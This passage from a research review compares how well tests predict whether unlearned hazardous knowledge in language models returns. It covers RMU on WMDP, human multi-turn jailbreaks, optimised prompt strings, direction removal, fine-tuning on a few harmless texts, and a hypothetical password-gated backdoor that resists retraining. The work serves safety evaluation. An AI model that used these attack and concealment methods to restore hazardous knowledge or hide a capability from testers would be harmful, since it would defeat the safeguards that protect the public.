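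In the eight working models, fine-tuning restored nearly all the accuracy that unlearning had removed. The accuracy lost therefore ranks the models perfectly by recovery, while the CoFi shift has a rank correlation of 0.68 with recovery. An output test run before the attack would have been the better predictor, but only of how much accuracy had been hidden. None of the eight models resisted fine-tuning, so the test had no resistant model to identify.

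CoFi is more useful for the last three models. They regained almost nothing, so their WMDP scores alone might have suggested that they were robust. The large shift on general text shows that unlearning had broken them, but general accuracy shows this just as clearly, since all three had fallen to about the level of guessing. Ataee and Triantafillou also note that the two measurements agree closely on this point.

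Collapse doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, either. After gradient ascent, another model, Zephyr-7B, had a general accuracy of 26%, and CoFi marked it as globally destroyed. The same kind of fine-tuning then restored 16.5 of the 30 points the model had lost on WMDP, so a tester who dismissed it as broken would have missed knowledge that was still in the weights.

### Comparing the forecasts

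The table gives each study's own headline figures.

| Study | Predictor | Attack to forecast | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Rise in accuracy under tampering | Prompts, on WMDP | 65 | Forecast of the strongest prompt attack improves from 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Song and colleagues | J-Access | Retraining on other forgotten authors, on TOFU | A selection from 398 | +0.35, or +0.33 after controls |
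| *Distance Is Not Enough* | FRAG | Retraining on forgotten and retained data, on TOFU | 30 | −0.78, against −0.36 for distance |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | CoFi shift on the forget set | Retraining on forget-set text, on WMDP | 11 | +0.65 |

These correlations can't rank the predictors, because the studies define recovery differently. Song and colleagues subtract the gain a never-taught reference model makes under the same training. *Distance Is Not Enough* and Ataee and Triantafillou use the unadjusted rise, which Xiao and colleagues caution is hard to compare between models that start from different accuracies. The correlations also depend on which models are included. Including untouched or broken models can raise a correlation, as it did for CoFi, and restricting the comparison to models that pass output tests can lower it, as it did for J-Access.

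Output tests contribute more than the papers' emphasis suggests. They can show whether a model has forgotten anything and whether it still works, and much of the apparent success of the internal measures comes from sorting models on those two points. But output tests are poor at distinguishing models that have forgotten to the same degree. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, an RMU model and an FRP model had extraction strengths of 0.056 and 0.062 before retraining, both close to the reference's 0.060. Retraining raised extraction strength by 0.644 in the RMU model and by 0.059 in the FRP model. Across all 15 of the smaller models, extraction strength before retraining had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the rise.

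These correlations are uncertain because the samples are small. If the 11 models in the CoFi study were independent, a correlation of 0.65 would be compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9. Under the same assumption, FRAG's reported correlation of −0.78 across 30 models would be compatible with true values from roughly −0.9 to −0.6. The actual uncertainty is greater because the models are not independent. Che and colleagues' 65 models come mostly from eight training runs, and the 30 in the FRAG study share five methods and two base models.

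The four studies also overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. J-Access and FRAG draw their main evidence from TOFU and methods in the OpenUnlearning collection, while the other two studies test closely related 8-billion-parameter Llama models on WMDP. Models learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can remove such facts more thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining. A predictor that works on TOFU may therefore rely on a difference that hardly exists in a model that learned hazardous knowledge in pretraining.

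Choosing the best of many candidate measures adds another risk, because it may have done best by chance. *Distance Is Not Enough* compared five ways to measure a weight's importance on the same 15 models and reported correlations from +0.57 to −0.92. FRAG uses the one that did best. Two of the five measures had correlations with the wrong sign. One of those two relied on squared gradients, which CoFi also builds on, but in a different way. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tested nine measures of how hidden states are arranged, at every layer, against several attacks on 44 or 45 unlearned models. Some measures were significantly related to the success of attacks by prompting and by steering the hidden states. Because the paper tested so many combinations of measure and layer, the strongest relations need confirmation on new models.

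No study has yet compared all three families of tests against the same attacks. Che and colleagues compare tampering attacks with prompt attacks but don't measure hidden states. Song and colleagues compare hidden states with output scores, and the FRAG and TRIAGE studies compare parameter changes with distance or accuracy. *Open-MMUnlearning* reports prompt attacks, retraining, probes and membership tests for models that handle images, but it scores probes and membership tests on their own scales, separate from recovery. A direct comparison would need a set of working models that had all forgotten to about the same degree. Researchers would also have to take every measurement before the attacks and choose attacks that weren't used to design any of the predictors.

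## What passing a test says about a safety intervention

In March 2024, models treated with RMU scored near chance on WMDP. Six months later, much harder tests recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, although RMU had changed little.

### The original claim

Li and colleagues first called their method CUT. They took the model's hidden states on two prompts, one describing it as an expert in a hazardous subject and the other as a novice. They then pushed its hidden states on hazardous text in the direction from expert to novice. The later version, RMU, uses a random direction instead.

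Li and colleagues first reported that CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on its cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but that average includes a drop from 52.4% to 22.9% on the virology questions.

Several further checks supported the result. Linear probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak string broke the original version of Yi-34B, a larger model, in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This test used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Li and colleagues also used 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning, so the forgetting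 extended to more dangerous material. If the same relation holds after an attack, a model that recovers its WMDP score has probably recovered some of the sensitive knowledge too.

An unlearned Mistral-7B regained its performance on the cybersecurity questions after fine-tuning on cybersecurity text. The appendix describes this text as the retained corpus in one place and the forgotten corpus in another. The difference matters because only the forgotten corpus could have taught the model the answers. Li and colleagues concluded that their method doesn't prevent relearning in models with public weights, and recommended it for models that a developer keeps behind an interface.

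### Human testers and ten general texts

A study with the same first author, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, soon tested RMU under those conditions. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and turned 43 of the biology questions into open-ended ones. Experienced testers could only chat with the model, over as many turns as they liked, and spent 240 hours in total. They succeeded on 11 more of the 43 questions (25.6 percentage points) than six automated attacks combined, two of which had access to the weights.

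The testers had no technical training in biosecurity, so they are unlikely to have supplied the answers themselves. They also found the task hard, and succeeded less often than testers did against four other defences on more general harmful requests (52% to 88%). The researchers suspect that attackers with a background in biology would do better. RMU thus made extraction slower, but it held up less well against people than its resistance to automated prompts had suggested.

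A month later, Łucki and colleagues published the result that most damaged RMU's reputation. They fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten general biology texts, which restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions to 61.6%, close to the original 64.4%.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki and colleagues also asked whether unlearning offers anything that ordinary refusal training doesn't. They trained another copy of Zephyr-7B with DPO on questions that GPT-4 had written from WMDP's documents. The training favoured a stock refusal over the correct answer for hazardous questions, and the correct answer for harmless ones. They scored every model by the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability, so a model couldn't lower its score just by refusing to answer.

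The table shows accuracy on the biology questions. "Removing directions" means deleting, at each layer, the direction that best separates the altered model's hidden states from the original's.

| Test or attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised string before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
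| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 general texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The logit lens revealed the least knowledge in the RMU model, yet every attack recovered more from that model than from the other two. A developer who had compared the three models by their hidden states would have chosen the intervention that was easiest to undo. The ten general texts restored 92% of the accuracy removed by RMU, 80% of that removed by refusal training and 66% of that removed by NPO. With 1,000 such texts, all three models regained all of their lost accuracy.

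Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning shares the weaknesses of refusal training and may have little practical advantage over it. The evidence for the shared weaknesses is strong, but it is less clear that RMU is worse than NPO and refusal training, because those two methods damaged the model more. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1% with RMU, 52.1% with NPO and 49.7% with refusal training, and a damaged model may recover less for that reason alone. The same caution applies to the suggestion that NPO shows signs of deeper unlearning.

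Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Deeb and Roger, Che and colleagues, and Ataee and Triantafillou each used retraining or other tampering to restore most of the accuracy that RMU had removed.

Plain accuracy nevertheless remains a standard way to report results on WMDP. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes accuracy on WMDP and MMLU as the benchmark's metric. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the biology and cybersecurity accuracies into one number,

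$$\text{Forget Acc}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Bio}^2+\text{Cyber}^2}{2}}.$$

The model in the first CUT results would score 27.2 on this scale, where guessing scores 25. That score alone would not distinguish it from a model that had never learned the material.

### Why 25% is the wrong target

A model that knows no biology can score well above 25% on WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly. RMU's 29.9% is far below that, which suggests that RMU disrupts how the model reads these questions as well as what it can recall.

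This also makes some recoveries ambiguous. The NPO model's 46.0% with the optimised string is no higher than the longest-option rule would give, so an attack could produce it by restoring the model's ability to use hints in the options. The RMU model's 61.6% is higher than that rule would give, though a model might reach it by combining several hints.

To measure knowledge more directly, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together, and the tester compares the probability the model assigns to each full answer.

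They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data scored at chance on the version without visible options. On multiple choice, they scored somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking (another name for representation rerouting), probably because the filtered models could still use the hints in the answer options. Choosing the method with the lowest multiple-choice score would therefore favor circuit breaking, although only the filtered models had missed most of the relevant training data.

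WMDP doesn't include versions of the models researchers usually unlearn that were never taught the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered versions of their models, so a tester can apply an unlearning method to an unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. The comparison is imperfect, since the filters also removed harmless text and may have missed some hazardous text, but it is much better than comparing with the 25% expected from guessing.

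### How much retraining each intervention withstands

Tamper-resistant training tries to keep the knowledge from returning when someone fine-tunes the model. Its best-known version, TAR, did well in Che and colleagues' experiments, but Łucki and colleagues note that it stops some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR as a baseline because it needs a lot of computing power, is delicate, and had made models less fluent in earlier tests. They also reviewed the field and found that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

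A model could pass every retraining test and still contain the knowledge it was supposed to forget. For example, a developer could make a model that reveals a dangerous protocol only after a secret password and that no one can fine-tune successfully. Attempts to retrain it would fail, so the protocol would appear to be gone. Slow relearning is therefore better evidence of removal when the intervention could not have interfered with training itself.

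Distillation avoids this problem by moving to new weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an experiment relevant to every output test. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities in both languages, until the difference between the two models' outputs was close to zero. They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

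All three models now gave nearly the same outputs on this text. When the researchers retrained them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model recovered quickly, while the fresh copy learned about as slowly as the reference. A parallel experiment, in which the skill to forget was multiplication and division, gave the same result. The models that had once learned the skill therefore still had the knowledge, even though their answers almost perfectly matched those of a model that was never taught it.

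This suggests a method in which a developer first suppresses the knowledge with ordinary unlearning, then trains a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that such copies relearned the knowledge much more slowly than the suppressed models, in some cases almost as slowly as a reference model trained on filtered data. However, the copy can still pick up any of the knowledge that remains in the outputs it learns from. RMU did worst in the arithmetic experiment, where its suppressed model still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of those it was meant to retain. With the best method, the suppressed model solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

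Training a fresh network takes a lot of computing, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. If $\alpha=0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, none of the old model remains. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues also report that it made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

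Filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning the knowledge at all. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

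Filtering depends on labels, and the model learns as much from a document the filter misses as from any other. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their collaborators (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) try to limit the effect of such misses by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, such as biology, before training begins. When a text is labelled as biology, the algorithm updates only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, it switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

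Unlabelled biology text tends to update the reserved weights too, because the network already uses them for that subject. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaked into the rest of the network, using a small bilingual model from which they meant to remove Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled text, compared with all of it under filtering.

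The retraining test used models with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text each needed before it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table lists these results with the others.

| Intervention | Model | Retraining | Result |
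|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 10 general biology texts | 61.6% on WMDP biology (original 64.4%) |
| RMU | 254M, Wikipedia | 13 million biology tokens, 50 steps | Full recovery |
| Weak filter | 254M, Wikipedia | 85 million biology tokens, 325 steps | Full recovery |
| Strict filter | 254M, Wikipedia | 92 million biology tokens, 350 steps | Full recovery |
| Gradient masking | 254M, Wikipedia | 92 million biology tokens, 350 steps | Full recovery |
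| Unlearning, then distillation | 100M, English and Korean | 500 steps on Korean | At best, nearly as slow as a never-taught reference |
| Filtering | 6.9B | 305 million tokens on biological threats, 10,000 steps | Substantial resistance |

The Wikipedia experiment is the fairest comparison because it used the same attack and the same target for all four models. Biology made up about 137 million tokens of the unfiltered model's training data. To reach the target, the RMU model needed about a tenth of that amount, and the others needed roughly two thirds. Part of the masked model's resistance may be general weakness, because it was slightly worse than the filtered models at predicting other text. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two curves met late in retraining.

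Step counts can't be compared across studies. A step contained about 260,000 biology tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and about 30,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, so 350 steps in the first used about as much biology text as 3,000 in the second. The small models were trained until they recovered, while the attack on the large ones stopped at a fixed budget, so nobody knows how much more text the large ones would have needed. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so their result is about predicting biology text, which is different from helping someone build a weapon.

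### Matching the test to the attacker's access

If users can reach a model only through an interface, the test should imitate an attacker who questions it patiently and at length. Results on RMU show why automated prompts alone aren't enough, so the test should also use human testers, including people who know the subject. If they can't extract the knowledge, other people with similar skill and time probably won't either. The developer can add a fine-tuning test as a safety margin against prompts that nobody has tried.

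Customers of a fine-tuning service train the model on their own data. The provider can screen that data for hazardous material, but ten general texts about biology contain none and should pass. The most relevant test for such a service is therefore retraining on harmless text, which RMU and circuit breaking both failed. Testers should try several kinds of harmless text, since Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but restored nothing in *Beyond Forgetting*.

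Li and colleagues suggest that the provider apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before the customer can use the model. Poor resistance to relearning would then matter less, because the suppression would come last. But the provider would have to repeat the output tests on every customer's model, and unlearning might damage what the customer had paid to add.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies, and an attacker can retrain the model on hazardous material for as long as the data and computing power last. The test that matches this threat is to retrain the model at length on the forgotten subject and compare it with a model that was never taught the subject. Even after the best possible result, the model could still learn the subject, but an attacker would have to supply the knowledge, as with a model that never had it.

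How much protection this gives depends on how much the data costs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their attack did not take much computation (about 17 hours on two processors) but argue that getting good training text is the bigger obstacle, noting that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure may overstate the difficulty for an attacker, who needs material on only one weapon, not a balanced benchmark.

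An attacker with the right document may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking withstood more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But no defence they tested survived fine-tuning combined with a document in the prompt. They add that anyone who can find the document can also read it, so the model's help may be limited. That help could still matter to a novice who has the paper but can't follow it.

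### When suppression is enough

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) match each threat to the depth of forgetting it requires. For copyrighted text, they consider it enough that the model stops reproducing it. For hazardous knowledge, they require true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the data. They find that none of the methods they review achieves this.

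Something close to that standard is reasonable for published weights. Applying it to every model is too strict and fits badly with the survey's view that the right method and test depend on the attacker's access. A developer who controls access can watch for suspicious questions, limit how many a user asks, block a prompt once it is known to work, and withdraw the model. Suppression then only has to make extraction slow enough for the developer to catch it with these other safeguards. Skilled testers spent 240 hours on 43 questions, which suggests that RMU can help slow extraction.

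Suppression also allows legitimate use. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original, which requires the developer to verify who the researchers are. Gradient masking would produce both versions in one training run, because the model keeps its biology knowledge until the developer zeroes the reserved weights.

One argument against relying on suppression is that it may fail together with other safeguards. If the same ten texts undo both RMU and refusal training, using both gives a developer little more protection against fine-tuning than using one. The two may complement each other better against prompts, since the human testers reported that several of their usual approaches worked poorly on the RMU model. No experiment described here measured how often a prompt that defeats one also defeats the other.

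A developer may also lose or give up control over access. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them or starts selling fine-tuning, a few texts can restore the knowledge left in a model that was safe enough behind an interface. Even while the developer keeps control, safeguards such as input classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining data could help protect closed models as well. They also cite the argument that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. A developer could use that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. By August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained in detail what it removed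 or how it checked the result.
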